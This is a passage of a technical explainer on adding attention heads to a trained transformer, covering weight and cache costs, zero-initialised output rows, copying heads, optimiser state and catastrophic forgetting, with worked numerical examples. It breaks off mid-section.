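# Adding attention heads to a trained transformer, and whether a model could extend its own architecture

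## What an attention head computes and what it costs to add one

An attention head is one of the parallel units that move information between positions in a text inside a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models. These models write text by predicting it a piece at a time. Engineers choose the number of heads before training, and it normally stays fixed afterward, though the mathematics doesn't require this. A developer can add another head to a trained model's attention layers and continue training, in the hope that the new head learns something the existing ones did not. Whether that is worth doing, and whether a model could do it to its own network, depends first on what a head computes and how many resources each one requires.

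### Inside a transformer layer

Before a language model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The length of that vector is the model's hidden width, which is 2,048 in the small model used as an example below. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a final matrix converts the vector at each position into a probability for every token that could come next.

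Layers add to these vectors and do not overwrite them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each position the residual stream: at any depth it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Gesmundo and Maile (2023), in *Composable Function-Preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures*, write a layer as two such additions. With X standing for a table that has one row per token, they are

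$$X' = X + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)), \qquad X_{\mathrm{next}} = X' + \mathrm{FFN}(\mathrm{Norm}(X'))$$

Norm rescales each row to a standard size. FFN, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the row by a matrix that widens it, sets the negative numbers to zero (newer models use smoother variants), and multiplies the result by another matrix that restores the original width. In a standard transformer, information passes between tokens only in the attention step, so a model needs attention heads to connect a pronoun with a name forty tokens back.

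### One head, and many heads as a sum

For every position, a head multiplies the incoming vector by three learned matrices and gets three much shorter vectors, often 64 or 128 numbers long. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, explains the query as what a token is looking for, the key as what each token makes available for matching, and the value as the information that gets mixed in once a match exists. The formula has hardly changed since Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer for machine translation. For head number i,

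$$A_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_i^Q)(XW_i^K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad H_i = A_i\,(XW_i^V)$$

where X is now the normalised residual stream and d is the length of the query and key vectors.

The head takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, then divides each result by the square root of d, the length of the query and key vectors. Without this division, the scores would tend to be large for long vectors, because the variance of the dot product grows in proportion to d. Large scores make softmax put nearly all the weight on one token, which leaves almost no signal for training. In a language model, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so that the model cannot read ahead while learning to predict. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. For instance,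 scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output is the average of the value vectors, weighted by these numbers.

The result is still only 64 or so numbers long, and it has to get back into a stream of width 2,048. That is the job of the output projection. Vaswani and colleagues describe it as a single operation on the whole layer: place the results of all h heads side by side and multiply by one large matrix. Cut that matrix into horizontal blocks, one per head, and the same multiplication becomes

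$$[H_1\;H_2\;\cdots\;H_h]\begin{bmatrix}W_1^O\\ W_2^O\\ \vdots\\ W_h^O\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} H_i W_i^O$$

This is ordinary block multiplication, and it is exact. McCormick (2025) points out that people tend to overlook the separate output blocks because the code never has to split them. Elhage and colleagues conclude that the heads of a layer are independent and additive, meaning that each computes its own result from the same input, multiplies it by its own block, and adds it to the residual stream. The only advantage of the large joint matrix is that it runs faster on the hardware.

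Adding a head means adding a term to a sum. The developer supplies three new input matrices and appends one block of rows to the output projection. Gesmundo and Maile note that the rest of the model needs no modification, since the attention step's input and output tables keep the same shape. If the new block of rows starts at zero, the model's output does not change at first. Removing a head means dropping its term from the sum. The original transformer had eight heads of 64 numbers each, which multiply to its width of 512. Many later designs kept that relation, but it is a convention, and a ninth head would also have worked.

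Additivity holds only within one layer. The next layer normalises the total and applies nonlinear steps to it, so a head's effect on the final prediction depends on what everything else has added to the stream. A new head is easy to attach, but nobody can work out from its weights alone how it will change the model's answers.

### Two kinds of head, and four terms from training

"Head" also has an older meaning, which causes confusion. Hugging Face, whose software library most open models run on, defines a head in its *Glossary* as the last layer of a network, which turns internal vectors into an answer for a given task, such as a label of "spam" or "not spam". Developers have routinely added such heads to trained models for years, and doing so doesn't change how the model moves information internally. From here on, "head" means an attention head.

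Pre-training is the long first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The example here is Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, released in September 2024 with weights that anyone who accepts the licence can download. Meta pre-trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens, and the training took 370,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips. Avoiding that much computation is the main reason to extend a finished model instead of starting over.

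Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, more specific dataset, usually by adjusting its existing weights. Hugging Face defines the term more narrowly, as freezing the trained weights and training a new output layer on top. A beginner who searches for "add a head and fine-tune" will therefore mostly find instructions for adding an output layer rather than an attention head.

An obvious precaution when adding attention heads is to freeze the old network, which means holding its weights fixed while only the new heads train. The old network's behaviour can still change, because its later layers receive the new heads' output through the residual stream.

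Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new material. The problem is older than language models. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), a paper on recovering lost abilities without retraining, cites a 1989 chapter by McCloskey and Cohen on "catastrophic interference". *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) tabulates earlier results that range from a loss of about 2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to one of about 10%. The usual remedy is to mix some of the old training text in with the new, but the original text is often unavailable, according to *A Deafening Silence* (2026).

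### The price of one head

Meta's model has a hidden width of 2,048, heads of dimension 64, and 16 layers. A complete new head needs a query, a key and a value matrix, each 2,048 by 64, and an output block of 64 by 2,048. Each of the four holds 131,072 weights, so the head adds 524,288 weights to a layer. One new head in every layer adds about 8.4 million weights, roughly 0.7% of the model's 1.23 billion.

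It is that small partly because attention accounts for a small share of this model's weights. From the matrix shapes, attention makes up about 14% of the total, the feed-forward layers about 65%, and the table of token vectors most of the rest.

The weight count understates how much computation a head needs, though. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind researchers, separates the arithmetic of the four matrices, which grows in proportion to the length of the text, from the arithmetic of comparing every token with every other, which grows with the square of the length. The two are equal when the number of tokens is twice the model's width, which here means 4,096 tokens. Meta's model accepts about 131,000 tokens, and at that length the comparisons take about 32 times as much arithmetic as the matrices.

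Adding heads also increases memory use, which is easy to overlook. A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step. It doesn't store queries, because the model uses each one only once. Raschka gives the cache's growth per token in each layer as 2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number. At two bytes per number, one additional set of keys and values adds 256 bytes per token per layer in this model, or 4 KiB per token across 16 layers. At full context length, that is half a gibibyte for each conversation in progress, whereas all users on a server share one copy of the weights.

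To reduce this overhead, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023) proposed grouped-query attention in *GQA*. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, whereas in the 2017 design each has its own. Sharing a single set among all the query heads is fastest but lowers quality somewhat. They converted T5 XXL, a large trained Google model, by averaging the key and value matrices within each group and then continuing pre-training for 5% of the original steps. With eight groups, the converted model averaged 47.1 on a mix of summarisation, translation and question-answering tests, against 47.2 for the original, and took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51. Averaging the old matrices worked better than keeping just one of them, and random new matrices did worst. This ranking follows how much of the trained model each method preserves, which makes a lucky setting a less likely explanation.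 The experiment merged heads and added none, but it is decent evidence that a trained transformer can tolerate changes to its heads, given some further training.

Meta's model uses this scheme, with 32 query heads in eight groups of four. A developer can therefore add fewer weights by putting a new query head in an existing group. The new head needs only a query matrix and an output block, which total 262,144 weights per layer, and it adds nothing to the cache because its keys and values are already stored there. It still adds the computation needed to compare tokens, and it can only match against keys, and copy from values, that the old heads already use.

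Standard implementations expect groups of equal size, and 33 query heads do not divide evenly into eight groups. A developer who wants to use standard software has to add either one query head to every group or a whole new group of four.

| Addition, made in all 16 layers | New weights per layer | New weights in total | Extra cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query head in one existing group | 262,144 | 4.2 million | none |
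| One head with its own keys and values | 524,288 | 8.4 million | 4 KiB |
| One query head in each of the eight groups | 2,097,152 | 33.6 million | none |
| A new group of four query heads | 1,310,720 | 21.0 million | 4 KiB |

Even the largest of these is under 3% of the model.

These calculations apply to most current open models, but not all. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counts 138 model designs in an online gallery, of which 96 use grouped-query attention or a close relative, 36 use latent attention, and only four use the classic form. Latent attention caches one compressed vector per token for all heads to share. In the example McCormick describes, 512 numbers supply the keys and values of 128 heads, so adding a head should not enlarge the cache. The textbook layer describes some of the largest models poorly. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion weights, uses a more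 efficient substitute for standard attention in 69 of its 93 layers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that it also replaces the plain residual sum with learned weights on the earlier layers.

Size is therefore no obstacle for an ordinary transformer. Three questions remain. Can a developer add a head to a trained model without damaging what the model already does? Will the head learn anything useful when the rest of the network has already learned to predict text without it? And could a model add a head to itself by writing and running the code that enlarges its network and trains the new part?

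## How a head is added without changing the output, and how it starts to learn

A developer can add a head to a trained transformer without changing its predictions by setting the new head's rows in the output projection to zero. Gesmundo and Maile prove that this works whatever the head's other weights are when it is added. Several ways of initializing a head preserve the output, but a few of them leave the head unable to learn, however long training runs.

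### The head-addition theorem

Take a layer with E heads, whose output projection has v rows for each head. Head number E+1 brings its own query, key and value matrices and v more rows at the bottom of the output projection. The theorem is that if those new rows are zero, the attention step gives the same result as before, for any text and for any numbers in the three input matrices. The proof takes one line of block multiplication:

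$$[H_1\cdots H_E\;\;H_{E+1}]\begin{bmatrix}W^O\\ 0\end{bmatrix}=[H_1\cdots H_E]\,W^O+H_{E+1}\cdot 0=[H_1\cdots H_E]\,W^O$$

The new head computes an output, but multiplying it by the zero rows gives zero. The feed-forward layer and every later layer therefore receive the same numbers as before, and the final probabilities don't change. Researchers call an enlargement with this property function-preserving. The same reasoning applies to adding several heads at once, and Gesmundo and Maile note that a developer can add heads to only some layers. *LOIRE* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule to enlarge models that keep receiving new data.

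The proof relies on only one fact about the architecture, that a head's result reaches the rest of the network only through its own rows of the output projection. It holds however the model encodes word order. It would fail for a design that normalised all the heads' results together before the output projection, because the new head would then change the old heads' results. On real hardware, a larger matrix multiplication may add its terms in a different order, so a developer checking the enlarged model should expect small rounding differences.

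The theorem applies only at the moment the model is enlarged, not to the training that follows. Gesmundo and Maile report no training experiments and leave open which starting values work best for training.

### The first two steps of training

A very small head makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. Let the head have dimension 1 and the residual stream width 2. The current token attends to two tokens with weights 0.8 and 0.2, and their values are 2 and -1. The head's result is

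$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times(-1)=1.4$$

Its output row is (0, 0), so it adds 1.4 × (0, 0) = (0, 0) to the residual stream.

During training, the software measures the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts the next token badly. It then works backward through the network to find the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each number increased. Suppose the gradient at the output of the attention step is (0.5, -1.0) for this token. The loss would fall if the first number went down and the second went up. The head's result of 1.4 multiplies the output row, so the row's gradient is 1.4 × (0.5, -1.0) = (0.7, -1.4). Plain gradient descent subtracts the gradient times a learning rate, so with a learning rate of 0.1, the row becomes (-0.07, 0.14).

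If the same token came up again, the head would now add 1.4 × (-0.07, 0.14) = (-0.098, 0.196). Both components lower the loss, which to a first approximation falls by 0.5 × 0.098 + 1.0 × 0.196 = 0.245.

The query, key and value weights don't change at all on this first step. To reach them, the gradient has to pass back through the output row, and the row was zero. For a head of any size, with H for the head's result and G for the gradient at the output of the attention step, the two relevant formulas are

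$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W^O_{\mathrm{new}}}=H^{\top}G,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial H}=G\,(W^O_{\mathrm{new}})^{\top}$$

The first is generally not zero, because random input matrices produce a nonzero H. The second is zero until the output rows have changed, and it is a factor in every gradient on the queries, keys and values.

On the second step these weights start to change too. If the gradient at the layer's output is still about (0.5, -1.0), the gradient at the head's result is 0.5 × (-0.07) + (-1.0) × 0.14 = -0.175. This is negative, so the loss would fall if the head's result rose above 1.4. Multiplying this gradient by each token's attention weight gives gradients of -0.14 and -0.035 for the two values, so training raises both. The gradients for the attention scores are -0.084 for the first token and +0.084 for the second. Training therefore moves attention toward the first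 token, whose value of 2 is above the head's current result.

A one-step delay hardly matters in a run of thousands of steps. Most language models are trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Every weight therefore moves by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient, so the first step here would take the row to about (-0.1, 0.1). On the second step, the query, key and value weights also move by nearly the full learning rate, even though the gradient reaching them through the small new row is weak.

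AdamW can't do anything with a gradient of exactly zero, though. If a developer sets the value weights to zero as well as the output rows, the head's result is 0, so the gradient on the row is 0 × (0.5, -1.0), which is zero. The row is also zero, so the gradient on the values is zero. Each gradient contains the other set of weights as a factor, so both sets stay at zero and the head never learns, although the model's output is preserved.

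The standard recipe also works in reverse. If the value weights start at zero and the output rows start random, the head still adds nothing at first, and the value weights receive the first gradient instead of the output rows. If the query and key weights both start at zero, however, all the attention scores are equal and the head takes a plain average of every token it can attend to. The gradient on the queries contains the keys as a factor, and the gradient on the keys contains the queries, so both gradients are zero and the head keeps averaging for the rest of training. At least one matrix in each pair, value and output or query and key, has to start with nonzero entries.

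### A mask that rises from zero to one

*Masked Structural Growth for 2x Faster Language Model Pre-training* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses another method to keep the new head from changing the output. It gives all of the head's weights ordinary random values, including the output rows, and multiplies the head's value vectors by a mask, a number that starts at zero and that training does not adjust. At first the masked value vectors are all zero, so their average is zero whatever the attention weights are, and the head adds nothing. The mask then rises linearly to one over a set number of steps, after which the layer is an ordinary one with more heads.

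One of their objections to zeroed weights is that some new units receive gradients similar to those of other units, which slows learning. This objection is fair when the weights going into a new unit are zeroed, but it applies much less to the head-addition theorem, where the input matrices stay random and different new heads give different results from the start.

A masked head contributes c × H × W, where c is the mask, H is the head's output before projection, and W is the head's block of output rows. Every gradient on the head's weights therefore has c as a factor. While c is zero, nothing in the head learns and only the old weights train.

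If the small head starts with a random output row of (0.3, -0.2) and the mask has risen to 0.1, the head adds 0.1 × 1.4 × (0.3, -0.2) = (0.042, -0.028). With the gradient at (0.5, -1.0), both numbers raise the loss, by about 0.049 in total. The gradient on the row is (0.07, -0.14), so one step of plain gradient descent moves the row only slightly, to (0.293, -0.186). A rising mask feeds an untrained head's output into the model whether or not it is useful, and the slow rise gives training time to correct it. Zero output rows avoid this problem because everything the head contributes comes from training.

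Yao and colleagues first chose a 5,000-step rise by intuition, then tested shorter ones on BERT-Large, a text-understanding model with 336 million weights, using a reduced dataset. After 10,000 steps, the loss was 3.36 with no gradual rise, 3.34 with a 100-step rise and 3.25 with a 250-step rise. It was 3.23 with rises of 500, 800 or 1,000 steps, so a few hundred steps were enough in that experiment.

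They also tested how much function preservation helps by removing the masks right after each enlargement. Their BERT-Large grew in stages, one of which increased the heads per layer from 12 to 16. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the masked version averaged 83.2 and the unmasked one 82.2, with a spread of about 0.2 between runs. On a faster schedule the scores were 79.1 and 77.9, so the masks raised the score by about a point in both cases. But the unmasked model still matched a model trained at full size throughout, which scored 82.2. With hundreds of thousands of training steps left, a network can recover from an enlargement that changes its output. A developer who plans only a short run has more reason to preserve the output exactly. These models also grew in layers, hidden width and feed-forward width, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from preserving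 the output when heads were added.

### Copying a head that already works

A head with random weights attends to tokens in no useful pattern, and the output rows have to learn from whatever it collects. A copy of an existing head starts with an attention pattern that training has already shaped. The idea of copying comes from *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015), a paper on image recognition. They duplicated a unit together with its incoming weights and divided its outgoing weights by the number of copies. A later method, bert2BERT, which Yao and colleagues summarise, treats each attention head as such a unit.

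For one head and one copy, the developer duplicates the query, key and value matrices and gives each head half of the original output rows. The two halves add up to the old contribution:

$$H\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}W^O+H\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}W^O=H\,W^O$$

Suppose the small head is now an established one, its result is still 1.4, and its output row is (0.4, -0.2). It adds (0.56, -0.28). After the head is copied and the output row is halved in both copies, each has the row (0.2, -0.1) and adds (0.28, -0.14), so the total is still (0.56, -0.28).

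At the first gradient step, both heads have the same result, so both rows receive the gradient (0.7, -1.4) and become (0.13, 0.04). Both results receive the same gradient of 0.2, so the queries, keys and values also change identically. The heads are still copies of each other after this step, and the next step again changes them identically, so the layer has more weights but computes only what one head could.

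Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SPARKLING*, call this the symmetry lock and prove that changing the optimiser from AdamW to Muon does not break it. AdamW gives two weights the same update if their gradients and running averages are the same. Muon, a newer optimiser, reshapes the update for a whole matrix so that a few directions don't dominate it. The copies still stay identical, because each of Muon's operations turns a matrix of two identical blocks into another matrix of two identical blocks.

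In the example, each of the two output rows takes a full step, so their sum moves twice as far as the single row would have. It ends at (0.26, 0.08), where the uncopied head would have reached (0.33, -0.06). If the learning rate on the output rows is halved, each row ends at (0.165, -0.03), and the sum is exactly (0.33, -0.06). Under plain gradient descent, the rate for the query, key and value weights must instead be doubled, because each copy receives only half the gradient. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *μpscaling Small Models* that, with such corrections throughout, a network made of exact copies computes the same function as the small network at every step of training, so exact copying alone adds computation but no ability. The proof covers a broad class of architectures that includes attention.

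#### Ways to separate the copies

The oldest way to make copied heads learn different things is to add noise. Chen and colleagues advise adding a small amount to the weights of every copy except the first, unless training already uses dropout, which switches off units at random and so treats copies differently. With noise, the enlarged network matches the old one only approximately. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) makes the usual compromise, using Gaussian noise small enough to keep the model close to its old function. Ma and colleagues instead tune the amount on small models and use the same setting on larger ones. In all of their experiments the tuned amount was above zero. It raised the starting loss above the smaller model's final loss, and the loss then dropped sharply within a few steps. Their language-model test enlarged each head from 160 dimensions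 to 320 and kept the number of heads at 12, so it is only indirect evidence about adding heads.

*LEMON* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) avoids the noise with an uneven split. It multiplies the output rows of the two heads by different fractions that add up to one, so the output stays exactly the same and the copies receive different gradients. The table shows three splits of the row (0.4, -0.2).

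| Split of the old row | Original's row | Copy's row | Gradient at original's result | Gradient at copy's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half | (0.2, -0.1) | (0.2, -0.1) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Three quarters and one quarter | (0.3, -0.15) | (0.1, -0.05) | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| All and nothing | (0.4, -0.2) | (0, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |

Under plain gradient descent, the uneven heads separate on the first step, because one head's values receive three times the gradient of the other's. With AdamW, if its running averages start fresh, they separate from the second step. AdamW divides out the factor of three, so both heads' values first move by the same amount. The two output rows also shift by the same amount, but because they started at different lengths, they generally no longer point in the same direction. The heads' gradients then differ by more than a constant factor, which makes the heads separate.

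The last line of the table combines copying with the head-addition theorem. *Successive Capacity Growth* (2026) uses this combination in a vision transformer. The new head copies an existing head's query, key and value weights, and its output rows start at zero. The existing head's weights don't change, and the new head can start from a working attention pattern.

Yu and colleagues leave the copies identical but give them different optimiser states. They keep AdamW's running averages for the old weights and reset them to zero for the new ones, so identical gradients produce different updates. When they copied the averages to both halves, or reset both, the two halves still received identical updates. Developers starting from a downloaded model usually can't use this method, because the release contains only the weights. With no old averages to keep, every weight starts with the same optimiser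 state, so these developers need noise, an uneven split or a different learning rate for the copies.

Freezing the original is simpler than all of these. If the original head keeps the row (0.2, -0.1) while the copy trains, the copy's row goes to (0.13, 0.04) on the first step, so the two differ without any added noise. Leaving the frozen head its full row and starting the copy's row at zero is neater still, because removing the new head then restores the original model exactly. On the first step, the copy's row moves to (-0.07, 0.14), which is exactly the change that plain gradient descent would have made to the frozen head's own row. At first, then, the new head acts as a correction to the old one's output. It begins to work as a separate head only as its queries, keys and values move away from the originals.

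### Which start trains best

The experiments suggest that how little these methods disturb the model is a poor basis for ranking them, although a developer can measure it in seconds.

Yu and colleagues trained a model with 2.5 billion weights on 200 billion tokens and widened it halfway through. They set the new weights to copies, random values or zeros, and tried each with and without rescaling to keep the typical size of the numbers inside the network constant. The versions without rescaling caused a smaller jump in loss at the moment of widening, but each ended with a higher loss than its rescaled counterpart. Among the rescaled versions, exact copying did worst until the researchers broke the symmetry, and then it did best. When they doubled the inner width of the feed-forward part, copying without their additional measures ended with a loss of 2.328 and an average score of 59.0 on 12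 tests, compared with 2.315 and 60.3 for the full method.

These runs kept the number of heads fixed, and a doubling is a much larger change than adding one head. The rule for random new inputs multiplies the weights by the square root of the ratio of the old width to the new. This factor is 0.71 for a doubling, but about 0.985 when a layer goes from 32 heads to 33. Scale, which matters so much in these experiments, may therefore hardly matter for a single added head.

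Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, added heads as part of doubling the model's whole width. The starting model had only 8.5 million weights and 8 heads per layer, and it was trained on simple children's stories. After 16 training steps, starting the added parts as exact copies of the old ones worked best in every comparison. After 128 steps, exact copies were still best when training used shuffled data and dropout. With data in a fixed order and no dropout, the best start kept the old network in one part of the widened model and left the added part dormant.

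That pattern fits the theory. Dropout makes copies diverge, so they can use their good starting point. Without any randomness they stay identical, and a dormant part with its own weights eventually does better. The result is more suggestive than solid, because Unlu changed the data order and the dropout together, repeated only some of the runs with a second random seed, and makes no claim about large models.

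None of these experiments tests the addition of heads on its own. For one or a few heads, setting the new output rows to zero still seems like the sensible default, because it preserves the output exactly and avoids the symmetry problem without noise or tuning. It is less clear whether the input matrices should be random or copied. Copying gives the new head a working attention pattern, but the head then starts with the same information that an existing head already supplies.

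### When the residual stream gets wider too

Keeping the hidden width equal to the number of heads times the head dimension requires widening the residual stream along with the attention layer. *Successive Capacity Growth* widens it by 64 for every added head. When the stream is widened, zero output rows aren't enough to keep the model's output unchanged, because of the normalisation step.

Most recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries, then multiplies the result by a learned scale. For the vector (3, 4), the average square is 12.5 and its root is about 3.54, so the division gives (0.85, 1.13). Adding two zeros to the vector lowers the average to 6.25 and the root to 2.5, so the same two entries become 1.2 and 1.6. Gesmundo and Maile correct this by multiplying the learned scale by the square root of the ratio of the old width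 to the new, here about 0.71. If Meta's small model were widened from 2,048 to 2,112 to make room for one head, the uncorrected numbers would be about 1.6% too large at every normalisation step.

LayerNorm, the older method, is harder to handle because it also subtracts the average, which padding can change. The vector (1, 2, 6) has an average of 3. Padding it with two zeros lowers the average to 1.8, and padding it with copies of the 2 and the 1 lowers it to 2.4. Yao and colleagues point out that copying works only if every entry gets the same number of copies, which means at least doubling the width. They instead add another mask inside the normalisation so that new entries don't count at first. Wang and colleagues pad with the average. The vector becomes (1, 2, 6, 3, 3), its average is still 3, and the new entries are zero after the subtraction. The spread still shrinks by a factor of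 the square root of 3/5, but rescaling the learned weights corrects for that.

Widening the residual stream also affects the whole model, because every layer shares it. The developer has to enlarge every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it, along with the table of token vectors. It is easier to let the attention layer's inner width exceed the stream's, as Yao and colleagues do by fixing the head dimension at 64 and letting the number of heads vary.

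Enlarging an existing head also requires a correction. Attention divides its scores by the square root of the key length, so lengthening the keys from 64 to 128 would shrink every score. Gesmundo and Maile multiply the old key weights by 1.41 to compensate and start the additional key weights at zero. A new head computes its own scores, so the old heads need no adjustment.

### Heads that share keys and values

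The theorem also holds for grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. *BELT* (2026) writes one group's contribution as a sum with one term per query head, so zeros in a new head's output block remove that head's term.

Yao and colleagues apply the mask to the new head's value vectors. But the old heads in a group share those vectors, so setting them to zero would make every head in the group output zero. The developer has to apply the mask to the new head's output instead.

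Sharing also affects training, because from the second step on, gradients from the new head reach the group's key and value matrices. If those matrices are trainable, training the new head also changes the keys the old heads match against and the values they copy. Freezing the matrices prevents this but limits the new head to the keys and values the group already has.

Standard software expects groups of equal size, so the order of the heads matters as much as their number. Suppose a developer adds one query head to each of the eight groups in Meta's model. If the software assigns heads to groups by counting down the list, appending the eight new heads at the end puts old heads in the wrong groups. The fifth head, which used to be the first in group two, would become the last in group one and read keys it never trained with. Zero rows for the new heads don't prevent this, because the misplaced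 heads are old ones. The developer has to insert each new head directly after the old heads in its group.

The other option is to add a whole new group. *Cost-Optimal Grouped-Query Attention for Long-Context Modeling* (2025) compared different head counts in models with 1.2 billion weights. Increasing the number of query heads lowered the loss more than the same increase in key-value heads, with diminishing returns for both. This favours adding query heads to existing groups. However, these models had their head counts set from the start, and a trained model that gains heads later may behave differently.

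### Optimiser state and learning rates

AdamW stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients and one of their squares. The old weights' averages may have built up over many training steps when the new weights are added. Yao and colleagues keep those averages and start the new weights' averages at zero. Yu and colleagues do the same to make copies diverge.

New rows appended to an old output projection can take oversized steps if the developer carries over the old matrix's step count. AdamW's running averages start at zero and are too low at first, so it corrects them by a factor that depends on the number of steps taken. PyTorch, the standard training library, keeps one step count for each matrix, and after several thousand steps the correction has almost no effect. With the common default settings, the new rows therefore take a first step about three times the normal size.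 If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow to more than six times the normal size within about a dozen steps. With the shorter averaging window that Unlu used for squared gradients, the same mistake would be nearly harmless, since the steps would never exceed the normal size by more than about 10%.

Storing the new head's output block as a separate matrix avoids the pitfall. Block multiplication guarantees that the sum over heads stays the same, and the new block gets its own step count. Separate storage also makes it easy to freeze the old block or give the new one its own learning rate, because training software usually applies these settings to whole matrices.

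Recommendations for that learning rate vary widely. Near the end of a long run, the old weights are trained with small steps, which may be too small for untrained weights. Yu and colleagues keep the old weights on their existing schedule and raise the rate for the new ones to 1.3 times the current value over 250 steps, after which it declines again. This lowered the final loss in every setting they tried. Wang and colleagues return to the full learning rate that a model trained from scratch would use, but let it fall faster. In *SCALE*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025) freeze the old network and train the added parts at a rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate they use for ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights. Freezing makes such a high rate less risky, since large steps can't overwrite the old weights.

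## What added heads learn from new material, and what the model forgets

If a new head's output rows start at zero, the model's predictions stay the same only until training begins. From the first training step on, the head adds to the residual stream at every position of every text, and ordinary training does not limit this to the new material.

Suppose a training step on Korean text changes the output row of the small head in the earlier example to (-0.07, 0.14). If the head's result on an English token is 0.9, the head now adds (-0.063, 0.126) to the residual stream at that token. Every later layer receives the changed numbers, even if its own weights are frozen. The loss is computed only on Korean text, so the training step doesn't account for the effect on English.

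If the old weights are frozen, deleting the added head would restore the original model, but the model may answer old questions differently while the head is in place.

### Frozen weights, worse predictions

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, to measure how large this effect can get. A perplexity of 26 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 26 equally likely tokens.

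The base model had 253 million weights in 12 layers and had been trained on about 118 million tokens of Wikipedia text. Lok added 36 layers after these, all copies of the originals, bringing the total to 857 million weights. Each new layer had a gate, a single number that multiplies everything the layer adds to the stream. The gates started at zero, so the enlarged model's output scores initially matched the original's exactly. Lok then froze all the original weights and trained the new layers for 9,000 steps on BookCorpus, a collection of books. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose from 25.9 to between 92 and 93 in all three runs.

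The new layers came after the 12 original layers, so the original layers still computed exactly what they had before. All the damage came from what the new layers added to the residual stream before the final output matrix.

Further training the same new layers on computer code raised perplexity on the books from 28 to between 437 and 481. Freezing the base did not prevent this forgetting, because the knowledge of the books was in the new layers, which were still being trained.

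Lok tested whether the added parts had stopped working by calculating how every output score would change if one gate rose slightly. For a probe of 256 tokens, this gives a list of 12.9 million numbers for each gate. The 36 lists form the columns of a matrix, and the rank of that matrix is the number of lists that aren't combinations of the others. Lok estimated the rank by counting the singular values (the strengths of the matrix's independent directions) that exceeded a thousandth of the largest. The count was 36 after enlargement and after every kind of training. The directions also stayed independent of a random sample of directions that the old weights provide.

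The count isn't automatic, since zeroing the outputs of a quarter, half or three quarters of the new layers lowered it to 27, 18 and 9. But it is coarse. Each gate stands for about 17 million weights, and the count treats a barely distinct direction the same as a strong one. A second measure, the effective rank, takes strength into account:

$$\mathrm{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

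where the σ are the singular values. Two directions with strengths 1 and 1 give an effective rank of 2, whereas strengths of 9 and 1 give only 1.38. At the moment of enlargement, 36 copied layers had an effective rank of 28.8, compared with 35.7 for 36 random ones. Copies therefore start out partly redundant, as one would expect. Lok did not test whether the less redundant start leads to better learning.

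The experiment shows that a model can forget without losing any capacity as measured by rank. Rank describes how many ways the output can change from its current value, so two models can have the same rank and give completely different answers. A variant closer to the head-addition recipe, with zero output matrices instead of zero gates, started with a count of zero and also reached 36.

Lok's results make it harder to predict how much damage a single added head would do. Lok added whole layers, more than tripled the size of one small model, and trained on no Wikipedia text during this phase. Adding one head to every layer of Meta's small model increases its number of weights by 0.7%. Those heads would write to the residual stream in the same way as Lok's layers, but they could well do much less harm.

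Freezing the old weights has led to much less forgetting in other work. In *Grow, Don't Overwrite*, Adila, Mazzawi and colleagues (2026) enlarged the feed-forward layers of Google's Gemma3-1B, froze the old weights and trained the new ones on tasks such as translation. Accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of ambiguous pronouns, hardly changed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same translation data reduced it to nearly zero.

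A WinoGrande question has two possible answers, so a score near zero is far below chance. The fine-tuned model had probably stopped answering in the expected form, which exact-match scoring counted as wrong. Such test scores can exaggerate forgetting or miss changes that perplexity would reveal. Adila and colleagues also identified the ten attention heads that mattered most for translation before and after training. Only five of the ten were the same in the enlarged model, although the old heads' weights had not changed.

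### New heads that can't write to the old stream

SCALE, the method that Lee and colleagues at Samsung SDS developed, restricts where the new parts can write. It adds heads, feed-forward units and extra entries in the residual stream, and it freezes every original weight. Each enlarged matrix then has four blocks, two for the old part of the output and two for the new part:

$$Y=WX+W^{12}X^{\mathrm{up}},\qquad Y^{\mathrm{up}}=W^{21}X+W^{22}X^{\mathrm{up}}$$

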